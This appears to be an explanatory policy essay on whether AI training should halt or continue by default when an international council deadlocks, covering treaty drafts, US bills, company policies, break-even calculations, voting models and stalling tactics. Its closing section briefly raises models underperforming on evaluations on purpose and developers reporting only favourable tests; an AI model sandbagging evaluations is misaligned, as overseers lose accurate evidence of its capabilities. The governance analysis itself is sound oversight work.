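Even without a ruling, Article XII allows a member to take "protective actions" when it has credible evidence that somebody is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort and, except in emergencies, should come after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member doesn't need the council's permission, and the other members agree not to treat a proportionate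 action as aggression. The council reviews the action afterwards but can condemn it only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto its own condemnation.

When the council deadlocks over cheating, the draft leaves each state to judge for itself. This probably gives both governments a reason to settle disputes, but it also makes a deadlock dangerous. The fallback is less helpful in a dispute about a pause order, because a state would have a weak case for attacking a data centre over a training run that was within the size limit and that its own inspectors had approved.

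### The earlier version had a majority rule

An earlier version of the agreement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft's council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The council has 24 hours to seek consensus on a change. If it doesn't reach consensus, the members vote, and the change is rejected unless a majority of those present and voting support it.

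This council can hardly deadlock when the required two thirds of its members attend, because any vote short of a majority counts as a rejection. As with a bare majority in the council of seven, a halt needs the same number of supporters under either default when everyone votes, which here is eight. The default would decide only ties, such as seven to seven with one member absent, and meetings that too few members attend.

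Under a majority rule, six states could tighten or relax the limits against the wishes of both the United States and China, because ten members are enough for a meeting and six of those ten are enough for a decision. The commentary in the If Anyone Builds It version acknowledges that governments may not trust a central body with this much power, and it suggests a narrow agreement between the two leading countries as an alternative. The November draft adopts that alternative, which is easier for Washington and Beijing to accept but makes deadlock much more likely.

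The two versions also have opposite defaults for medium-sized runs. Under *Article IV* of the earlier text, if the agency doesn't respond to a report of a planned run within 30 days, the run is approved. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, though governments can appeal against excessive delay. An overwhelmed agency that missed the deadline would therefore let a run start, while one that wanted to stall could delay it for months by sending repeated notices. In the November draft, the run waits in both cases.

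Under the earlier draft, an exemption from the limits needs two thirds of the council, or ten of fifteen votes, so six members can block one. Under the November draft, either of the two members can block one. The agency in the earlier draft can also issue pause orders, and no single government can veto them, so the United States would not have the veto it has in the biological weapon example.

Under *Article X* of the earlier text, a majority of the council can order a challenge inspection, so a suspected country cannot block it with its own vote. The country may still be able to delay the inspection, because both versions require the inspected government to approve the members of the inspection team. Lists of inspectors approved in advance are meant to address this, but they would help only if governments had approved enough names.

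When the council recommends an amendment to the earlier treaty, the amendment passes unless a member state rejects it within 90 days. One objection blocks it, as under a consensus rule, but a government that does nothing counts as having agreed.

### Other proposals leave more unsettled

One draft treaty for a global compute cap also bans AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. A future international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and superhuman AI safely, so the ban would stay while the evidence was weak or disputed. Members would meet at least once a year to review the limit, but the draft sets no voting threshold for changing it. The agency doesn't exist yet, and members promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it. If those talks failed, the ban would probably stand, and nobody would have clear authority to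 adjust it.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten set out a conditional AI safety treaty proposed by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. Its summary gives no voting rule for the AI safety institutes that could pause development, and no default outcome if they deadlock. A power to pause suggests that training would continue by default until the institutes used it. But the treaty would also require audits of models, security and company practices above a compute threshold. An unfinished audit would stop training if developers had to pass the audits before they trained a model, but not if the audits ran alongside training, so two countries could sign the treaty with opposite ideas of what would happen when the institutes disagreed.

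Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" that blocks training above a compute threshold. They reject capability tests as the main trigger because tests miss risks that nobody has thought of. They suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold, using the tests to measure how much capability developers can now get from the same compute. If the panel stopped meeting or could not agree, the old threshold would remain and become weaker each year, as in the MIRI draft. They cite the EU's AI Act as a way to keep thresholds current, because it lets the European Commission update them without a full vote of the European Parliament. They also propose chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, which would build halt-by-default into the hardware.

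Another way to avoid deadlock is to choose members who are less likely to disagree. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an international project to build highly capable AI. It argues that this would be less vulnerable to a Security Council stalemate than a UN-led project. But the project would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. These drawbacks would be much more serious for a halt agreement, which needs China's participation to work.

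### American bills and regulators that don't act

A domestic regulator doesn't need a foreign government's consent, but it can still fail to act because it lacks staff, time or political support. By early December 2026, none of the main American proposals for regulating frontier AI had become law. Most concern the release or use of models, while a halt agreement concerns training. This is a limitation, since Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to intervene before anyone trains a dangerous model. After that, the company has the model, and governments must control how people use it.

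Two proposals would let the government restrict or block AI models but would presumably leave a model available if the government did not act, which makes them forms of continue-by-default. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted a similar power to block unsafe models, along with a legal duty of care for AI companies.

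The most developed House bill is *The FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill. Three of the four kinds of incident did not require anyone to have been harmed. The commentary concluded that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. The government might therefore receive an early warning about a model and have no power to respond.

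Inaction was also likely because the bill gave a new office 180 days to write the necessary regulations but, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* pointed out, did not authorise funding for the office or give it special hiring powers. If the office missed its deadline, developers would carry on without the rules. Sponsors have since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the new version would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

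The same article describes two stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so by default the model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing. This default would be weaker if silence after a deadline counted as approval, as it did in the earlier treaty draft. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which comes closer to a rule about training. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and even then there would be no limit until the government set one.

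Anthropic circulated a bill that would make intervention harder. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An agency would have to bring the case, and a judge would have to find the evidence convincing. If experts were evenly divided about a model, the government would probably lose.

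Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would bar a developer from deploying a covered model unless it took part in a federal evaluation programme and handed over whatever the programme requested, including code and training data. The ban depends on the developer's conduct rather than the regulator's verdict, so a slow evaluation might not delay a release as long as the developer had cooperated. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models the bill covers, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. If Congress did nothing, the old compute-based definition would stay in force by default while developers learned to do more with less compute.

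Federal reviews of new frontier models are voluntary for now, under an executive order that Roll Call reported in 2026. A developer can release its model without a review.

### Proposals and policies from the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the government did nothing during the wait, the company could presumably go ahead, so the default would be to halt for two or three months and then continue. Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block risky training, which it would need if it found a problem it could not resolve within the wait.

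The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed successive limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would agree on the limits and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The default at each limit is therefore to halt, because a company that could not show this would have to stay below it. But the limits would change over time, and the companies could fail to agree on the next one. If the old limit stayed in force until they agreed, any company could hold the others back by refusing a new one. If the old limit expired, a company that wanted to go faster would have a reason to refuse.

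Companies also have their own safety policies, which can apply before anyone is sure that a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company meets if it either observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended stock-market filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A company ruling on its own models cannot deadlock as a council can, and an outsider who disagrees has no vote. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research, but METR could only publish its view.

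## Which mistake costs more, a needless halt or a missed danger?

When the council deadlocks, either default can be wrong. If negotiators could estimate the probability of danger and how much harm a needless halt and a missed danger would each do, they could work out which default would do less harm on average.

Let *p* be the probability that the training is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed danger. A halt costs *F* if the training was safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Continuing costs *M* if the training was dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Halting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

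*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the two mistakes do equal harm, halting is better only when danger is more likely than not. If a missed danger does nine times as much harm, halting is better whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. The harm from a missed danger, *M*, includes only what a halt would have prevented, so it is smaller if a country outside the agreement would train the same model a few months later.

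### How long the deadlock lasts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missed danger does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1 unit for each month of halt. The harm from a false alarm then grows with the length of the deadlock.

| Length of deadlock | *F* | Halting is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1% |
| 6 months | 6 | 6% |
| 1 year | 12 | 11% |
| 5 years | 60 | 37.5% |
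| 10 years | 120 | 55% |

A council that expects to settle the question within six months can therefore halt on fairly weak evidence. For a five-year halt, it would need evidence that the chance of danger was above one-third.

Nobody knows in advance how long a deadlock will last, so the drafters would have to use an average length. Suppose nine deadlocks in ten end after three months and the tenth lasts ten years. The average is 14.7 months, and 12 of those months come from the one long deadlock. The break-even probability is then about 13%, compared with 3% if every deadlock lasted three months. A small chance of a deadlock that lasts years can therefore weaken the case for halt-by-default more than the usual delay does.

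The harm from a halt may not grow evenly either. The first month may do little harm if developers spend it on tests they needed to do anyway, while later months may harm the leading state more as its rivals catch up.

### Danger that grows month by month

In the table, a missed danger is a single loss of 100, however long the deadlock lasts. That suits a training run that produces one dangerous model, but not a programme that keeps producing stronger ones. If dangerous training does 2 units of harm a month on average, *M* is 12 after six months and 120 after five years, while *F* is 6 and 60. The break-even probability is one in three in both cases, because *F* and *M* both grow in proportion to the length of the deadlock.

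A catastrophe that can happen only once falls between these cases. If dangerous training has a 2% chance each month of causing a loss of 100, the break-even probability is 34% for a six-month deadlock and 46% for a five-year one. It still rises with the length of the deadlock, but much less steeply than when *M* is fixed.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two sources of danger. "State hazard" is the monthly chance of catastrophe from operating a model of a given ability. "Step hazard" comes from advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on how far the ability rises, not how fast. A training halt pauses step hazard, but state hazard continues because developers and customers keep using the existing models.

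A month of halt therefore lowers the total risk only if the safety research done in that month removes more future danger than the existing models add. Gan works through an example based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, the most capable AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual rate removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A halt at the beginning is then well worthwhile, but by month 15.9 another month of halt raises the total risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little later hazard is left to remove.

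This could be a problem for a capability trigger, which would probably take effect late in the process. But in Gan's main model, the danger ends once the strongest system exists. A government that thinks this system is the main danger would expect much more danger ahead, so it would still have a reason to halt in month 16. If safety research achieves nothing, though, a temporary halt in this model only adds risk.

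### Learning from a split vote

The rule also depends on *p*, the probability of danger, and a deadlock gives some evidence about it. Suppose *p* is 20% before anyone votes. Five independent assessors then examine the model, and each is right 70% of the time, whether the training is dangerous or safe. A "danger" verdict is 70% likely if the training is dangerous and 30% likely if it is safe, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3. A "safe" verdict divides them by 7/3. Opposite verdicts cancel out, so only the margin between the two sides matters.

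| Assessors who find danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | less than 1% |
| 1 of 5 | 2% |
| 2 of 5 | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 37% |
| 4 of 5 | 76% |
| 5 of 5 | 95% |

A 20% probability of danger means odds of 1 to 4. A three-to-two split for danger raises the odds to 7 to 12, or about 37%. With *M* fixed at 100, that easily justifies a six-month halt but not quite a five-year one. Even if three of the five find the training safe, the probability of danger is still 10%, enough to justify a six-month halt. A four-to-three split on a council of seven has the same margin of one, so it also gives 37%. On a council of two, a disagreement between equally accurate states leaves the probability at 20%.

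These figures assume that members vote on the evidence. Suppose two of the five always vote to halt, perhaps because their own developers are behind. A three-to-two vote for a halt then means only one of the other three found danger, and the probability of danger is 10%. If two members always vote to continue because their developers are ahead, the same tally means all three others found danger, and the probability is 76%. An outsider can't tell from the tally alone which of these is true.

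A unanimous finding of danger is also weaker evidence when the assessors share a source. If all five repeat one report from the technical body, and that report is right 70% of the time, their agreement raises the probability of danger only to 37%. Separate estimates from experts who ran their own tests would be much more useful to the council than a count of governments that read the same document.

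### Strategic votes

The voting rule may also lead members to vote against their own evidence. Suppose training stops only if all five assessors vote to halt. An assessor whose evidence points to safety can then change the outcome only if the other four vote to halt. If those four voted on their evidence, there are four findings of danger and one of safety, and the probability of danger is 76%, so she might reasonably vote to halt too. If several assessors reason like this, all five may vote to halt when only two or three found danger.

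*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models this problem for juries. In the model, a unanimity rule can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, although people often assume that it protects innocent defendants and only acquits more guilty ones. The chance of convicting an innocent person can even rise with the size of the jury. Under any rule that requires a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the jury grows.

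The same thing can happen in reverse under halt-by-default. If all five must vote to continue, the vote of an assessor who found danger matters only when the other four have voted to continue. If they followed their evidence, the probability of danger is then only 2%, so she may vote to continue as well, and a rule meant to prevent missed dangers could cause some.

There is good reason to think a council would do better than this. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) considers juries whose members can talk before they vote, and juries whose failure to agree leads to a mistrial. Under certain conditions, jurors then vote honestly, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. Council members would certainly talk, and a deadlock would resemble a mistrial if it led to new tests and another vote. If the default instead stayed in force for years, a deadlock would be more like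 the verdict in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, where any dissent means acquittal.

Both models suit a panel of experts better than a council of governments, because jurors in these models want the right verdict and may differ only in how much they fear each mistake. A government that wants a halt for commercial reasons would vote for one regardless of what its assessors found.

### Irreversible mistakes and the value of waiting

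So far, the council has chosen between halting and continuing as if it could never learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn more matters when one choice is irreversible. A government that preserves a wilderness today can still develop it next year, but it can't undo the development if the wilderness turns out to be valuable. Arrow and Fisher concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that when development would irreversibly destroy a natural environment, an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat.

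In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. According to Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, economists later identified a similar value in business investment, where a firm can't fully recover the cost of a new factory.

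The earlier example shows how large this value can be. If the probability of danger is 20%, *M* is 100 and *F* is 1 a month, continuing has an expected loss of 20 and a five-year halt has an expected loss of 48 (80% of 60). If these are the only options, the council should continue.

Now suppose a six-month halt would give researchers time for a trial that shows for certain whether the model is dangerous. If it is safe, training resumes after a loss of 6 units. If it is dangerous, training stays stopped and the council avoids a loss of 100. The expected loss is only 4.8, so waiting is by far the best choice. A government that thinks danger is unlikely could therefore still support a halt.

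The result depends heavily on how much the trial reveals. If the trial is right 80% of the time, a finding of danger raises the probability of danger to 50%, which is enough to justify another five years of halt, and a finding of safety lowers it to 6%. The expected cost is then 18.4, barely below the cost of continuing at once. If the six months produce no information, the expected cost is 24.8, and continuing at once would have been better. The case for halt-by-default is therefore strongest when the agreement also provides for tests that could settle the dispute, such as the randomised trials with non-experts that Righetti recommends.

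In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) applied similar reasoning to how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, nobody knows whether the technology will cause a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it can't stop using it if one happens. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely. The best policy in the model is to start in the least risky industries and expand as confidence grows.

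*Regulating Transformative Technologies* gives a worked example that assumes a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average. The damage would be one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop. If AI raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. Faster growth justifies more delay partly because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and partly because a short delay matters less when future benefits are large. The abstract of the published version limits this result to cases where the damage to society is large.

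The model is about using AI, not training it, and it assumes that society learns at the same rate however many industries adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning. If people discover AI's harms mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting, and the argument for caution weakens. A training halt at least lets people keep using existing models and learning from them.

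### Delay also has irreversible costs

The argument from irreversibility doesn't settle the matter, because a council can't undo everything a halt does. The OECD guidance makes the general point that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. For example, a patient who dies during a halt can't benefit from a medicine that AI helps to develop afterwards.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom centres his case against long delays on the people who would die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a successful superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could have saved most of them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching it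 at once is better for people alive today than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

Each person loses 1,360 years of life from a needless permanent halt and 40 from a missed danger. By the break-even rule, a permanent halt is therefore justified only if the probability of danger is above 1,360 / 1,400, or about 97%. A needless temporary halt takes away far less. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year, so people lose an average of about 17 years of life from a six-month delay. If halting a dangerous system saves only people's remaining 40 years, the threshold is about 30% for a six-month halt and about 80% for a five-year halt.

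But if researchers use the six months to make the system safe, missing a danger means people lose the whole 1,400 years, because they could have had them by waiting. The chance of danger needed to justify the halt then falls to about 1%, compared with 30% if the halt only postpones the problem, under the same assumptions about death rates. People who disagree about halting may therefore disagree more about what researchers would achieve during the halt than about the value of life.

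In Bostrom's models, whether to wait depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait under his formula is 3.2 years if the risk falls by a fifth each year. If it falls by only 5% a year, launching immediately is better, because too many people would die before the risk fell much. He favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing, typically for months or a few years, when researchers can study the real system. A late capability trigger would fit this timing better than an early ban.

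Bostrom's calculation counts only people now alive, and it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a random tenth of the population. By that standard, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which most people would reject. He acknowledges at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the perspective of minimising extinction risk. Someone who also cares about future generations would make *M* much larger. In the online discussion of the paper, he agreed that caring about one's children favours a longer delay, although caring about one's parents favours a shorter one.

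Delay also leaves people exposed to other threats for longer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a well-behaved superintelligence could reduce dangers such as engineered pathogens. Whether delay lowers the total risk of extinction then depends mainly on whether AI is more dangerous than the other threats combined.

A halt could make AI more dangerous later. If chips and training methods improve while training is stopped, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it resumes, an effect known as an overhang. If the number of operations needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, developers would need only a ninth as many after a two-year halt. Restrictions on chips and research, such as those in the MIRI draft, would reduce the overhang but make the halt more burdensome.

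Bostrom also warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. Each time the date for resuming arrived, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. He worries more about this with "a coordinated international body with broad discretion over timing", which describes a council under halt-by-default fairly well. If that happened, the loss from a needless halt would be closer to Bostrom's 1,360 years than to his 17.

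### How much risk economic growth might justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs extinction risk against higher incomes. A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might end the world. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss of life from running the AI for another year is worth 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so society should continue. At 2%, the loss is 12% and society should stop at once. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up", so the important result is that a small change in the risk reverses the decision.

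The answer also depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last and the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the best choice in Jones's model is to run the AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

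In a second model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts AI. The alternative is 2% growth without AI, and society has to decide how large a risk to accept. The table shows how changing a single assumption alters Jones's and Bostrom's answers.

| Assumption that changes | Answer under one value | Answer under another |
|---|---|---|
| How fast extra income loses its value (Jones) | Slowly: accept a risk up to 35% | Faster: accept up to 4.9% |
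| AI's effect on death rates, if extra income loses its value faster (Jones) | None: accept up to 4.9% | Halves them: accept up to 29% |
| Weight on the future, if AI gives unlimited income but doesn't change death rates (Jones) | Lower weight: accept up to 7.1% | Higher weight: accept up to 3.1% |
| Weight on the future, if AI gives unlimited income and halves death rates (Jones) | Lower weight: accept up to 30% | Higher weight: accept up to 91% |
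| Speed of safety progress, from a 20% starting risk (Bostrom) | 20% a year: wait 3.2 years | 5% a year: launch now |

Longer lives change Jones's answer so much because they are directly comparable with the lives at risk, while extra income is worth less and less to people who are already rich. Caring more about the future can therefore make the risk of extinction either more or less acceptable, because it gives more weight both to the loss from extinction and to the longer lives of every later generation.

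Jones's thresholds and Bostrom's 97% figure both come from comparing using AI with never using it, so they are too high for a council considering a halt of a few months. They are more relevant to the default for lifting a halt, because the halt could last for decades. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people should accept even more risk, because they gain from the benefits of AI but don't count the loss of future generations. A government could behave similarly if it counted only its own citizens.

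### Estimates of the danger

Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary by more than a factor of ten. The AI Futures Project's 75% estimate is for an 18-month race at full speed. Gan contrasts it with the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25% estimate of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and with surveys of AI researchers whose median answers were 5% to 10%. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. They also cite estimates of the chance of catastrophe from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (20%) and Dario Amodei (10% to 25%).

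None of these numbers is the *p* in the break-even rule, because they describe AI development as a whole, often over decades, while a council must judge one training run or one class of runs. If a total risk of 10% were spread evenly over ten runs, each would carry about 1%. But a run that has reached a capability trigger isn't typical, because the trigger's designers set it where they think the risk rises sharply. Expert estimates for individual runs would help a council more than another survey about the overall risk to humanity.

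Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Under the break-even rule, halting at 10% is right if a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a needless halt. Few people would dispute that a missed danger is that much worse than a needless six-month halt, but Scher and colleagues expect their halt to last for decades. They concede that it would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They believe racing ahead would be worse on balance, partly because extinction is permanent.

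Gan is one of the few to estimate both costs in the same model. A developer puts all its chips into safety research for a year, then follows its original path a year late, using its remaining chips for more safety research. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. Gan reports the two results separately and doesn't convert lives into money.

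The fall to 8% depends on safety research being at least 69% as productive as in the main scenario. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so Gan derives that productivity from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict regulation could cut the risk to about 40%. In Gan's model, the halt also starts before the most dangerous systems exist, and the idle chips are used for safety research. A deadlocked council that stopped training but let developers use the chips to serve customers would gain much less, because safety knowledge in Gan's scenario then grows less than a quarter as fast.

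## Who gains from stalling under each default?

The break-even rule for a halt depends on how long a deadlock lasts, and council members can influence that. A member that prefers the default to the likely ruling gains from every day without a ruling, even if it never wins the argument. Under continue-by-default, that member is usually the state whose company is training the model (the developer's state), because the run goes on while the council argues. Under halt-by-default, it is usually a rival state, whose own developers may catch up while the run is stopped.

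### A 100-day run and a 120-day procedure

Suppose a training run takes 100 days. On day 40 a test suggests that the model has reached the trigger, and the technical body opens a case. The agreement allows 60 days for further tests, 30 for the report and replies to it, and 30 for the council to debate and vote. These add up to 120 days, so the ruling should come on day 160.

| | Continue-by-default | Halt-by-default |
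|---|---|---|
| Nobody stalls | Run ends on day 100, ruling comes on day 160 | Run pauses on day 40, and ends on day 220 if the council lets it resume on day 160 |
| Members stall for 60 days | Run ends on day 100, ruling comes on day 220 | Run pauses on day 40, and ends on day 280 if the council lets it resume on day 220 |

Under continue-by-default, the developer finishes the model 60 days before the ruling even if every council member acts in good faith, so it gains nothing by stalling. The council could still rule on day 160 that the run should have stopped, but it would then need power over how people use the model, which an agreement about training may not provide.

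Stalling matters more when the procedure is short. If a ruling took 45 days, it would come on day 85, with 15 days of training left. A single 30-day postponement would move it to day 115 and let the run finish. In general, a ruling can stop a run only if the day the case opens, the length of the procedure and any delay add up to less than the length of the run. The developer's state can also be slow to report the first warning sign, or its company can shorten the run by using more chips.

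Under halt-by-default, the developer wants the case to open and close early. If its plans were ready, it could apply 120 days before it meant to start and lose no time. This works for a limit on run size, but less well for a capability trigger, which depends on tests of a partly trained model.

For the same reason, a rival wants the case to drag on. Each 30-day postponement delays the developer by another 30 days. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that the American lead over China is about seven months. If Chinese developers could keep training, a 120-day pause would use up more than half of that lead, even without any postponements. The pause would do little other damage to the run, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can restart from the latest one.

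### Five ways to stall

The default determines which side can use each of these tactics.

| Tactic | Under continue-by-default | Under halt-by-default |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for more tests | The developer's state wants stronger proof of danger before a vote to halt | A rival wants stronger proof of safety before a vote to continue |
| Disputing definitions | The developer's state argues that the trigger doesn't cover this ability | A rival argues that the developer hasn't met the conditions for resuming |
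| Withholding access to the model | The developer's state delays the tests | No use to anyone, since it prolongs the developer's own halt |
| Staying away from the vote | The developer's state denies the council the votes to halt | A rival denies the council the votes to continue |
| Linking the issue to unrelated demands | The developer's state will accept a halt only in return for, say, a trade concession | A rival will let training resume only in return for, say, looser controls on chip exports |

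Requests for more tests are the hardest to refuse because they are often justified. A six-month trial with non-experts, for example, can be worth the wait. But a state that wants to delay the vote can give the same reasons for a trial as a state that wants the results. Finke expects that companies with money at stake will try to satisfy whatever condition relaxes the limits, regardless of its purpose, and that others may work to keep the limits even after AI development has become safe.

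Arguments over definitions can also last a long time. Suppose the trigger is "doing AI research without human help", and a model runs every experiment itself but needs a person to approve the budget. The developer's state could say that the approval counts as human help, and rival states could say that it doesn't. Both readings are reasonable, so the council might spend weeks on the wording before looking at any test results.

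Linkage works only for a state whose vote the council needs, and it works best against a state that needs a quick ruling. Under halt-by-default, that is the developer's state, which may make concessions to end the halt. Under continue-by-default, it is the most worried state, which may have to make concessions to get a halt that it believes would protect everyone.

Four of the five tactics are available to whichever side gains from stalling under the default. Only the developer and its government can withhold access, because only they have the model. Under halt-by-default, a rival could be slow to name its inspectors or keep its own test results to itself, but it couldn't stop the technical body from testing. Halt-by-default therefore removes one tactic from the developer's state without giving its rivals an equally strong one.

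### Making silence expensive

When a contract has a gap, courts usually supply the term that most parties would have chosen. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes supply a term that one party dislikes, so that it has a reason to raise the subject before signing and reveal what it knows. They called this a "penalty default".

One of their examples is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to make a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the miller his lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. A miller with an unusual amount at stake must therefore tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. The rule penalises the miller because he has the information.

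In a dispute over a training run, the developer has most of the information. Halt-by-default is a penalty default for the developer, since training stays stopped until it has persuaded enough members. Continue-by-default puts the burden on the states that want a halt, which know less about the model. They may even need evidence of danger before they can get the tests that would provide it. According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, an article from the law firm Wiley, US regulators could once order tests of an industrial chemical already in use only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk, and that finding often depended on the data the tests would produce. A council that had to vote before it could order tests would face the same difficulty.

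A developer might reveal everything it knows if silence counted against it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) supports this with the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may stay silent or be vague, but can't lie. If the label promises "at least six", buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they should conclude the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the statement, the seller does best by giving the exact number. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

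The same reasoning applies if we replace the apples with ten dangerous tasks and the developer knows how many its model can complete. If the developer says nothing, the council should assume the model can complete all ten. A developer whose model can complete only two will therefore say so and prove it. One whose model can complete nine may stay silent, because disclosing that would lead to a halt anyway, but the council loses nothing by treating its silence as a bad result.

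Council members can reason this way under either default. Under continue-by-default, training goes on unless enough members act on their suspicion. If a council of seven needs five votes to rule, the developer can stay silent as long as three members are on its side. Under halt-by-default, the developer needs the support of five members, and it can't win over the doubtful ones by saying nothing.

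The argument requires evidence that others can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify. "Our model is safe" is like the doctor's claim. "Our model completed two of these ten tasks when the technical body ran them" is much more like the diamond's weight, if the tasks are well chosen and the model performed as well as it could.

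### Selective evidence and deliberate failure

A developer can mislead the council without saying anything false. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to show.

The same problem can arise with test results. In the example of the five assessors, the probability of danger was 20% and verdicts were right 70% of the time. With those figures, a single "safe" result lowers the probability of danger to 10%. But if the developer runs five tests and reports only one that came out "safe", the result is much weaker evidence, because even a dangerous model would give at least one "safe" result 83% of the time. A council that knew about the five tests would put the probability of danger at 17%, while a council that didn't know would wrongly put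 it at 10%.

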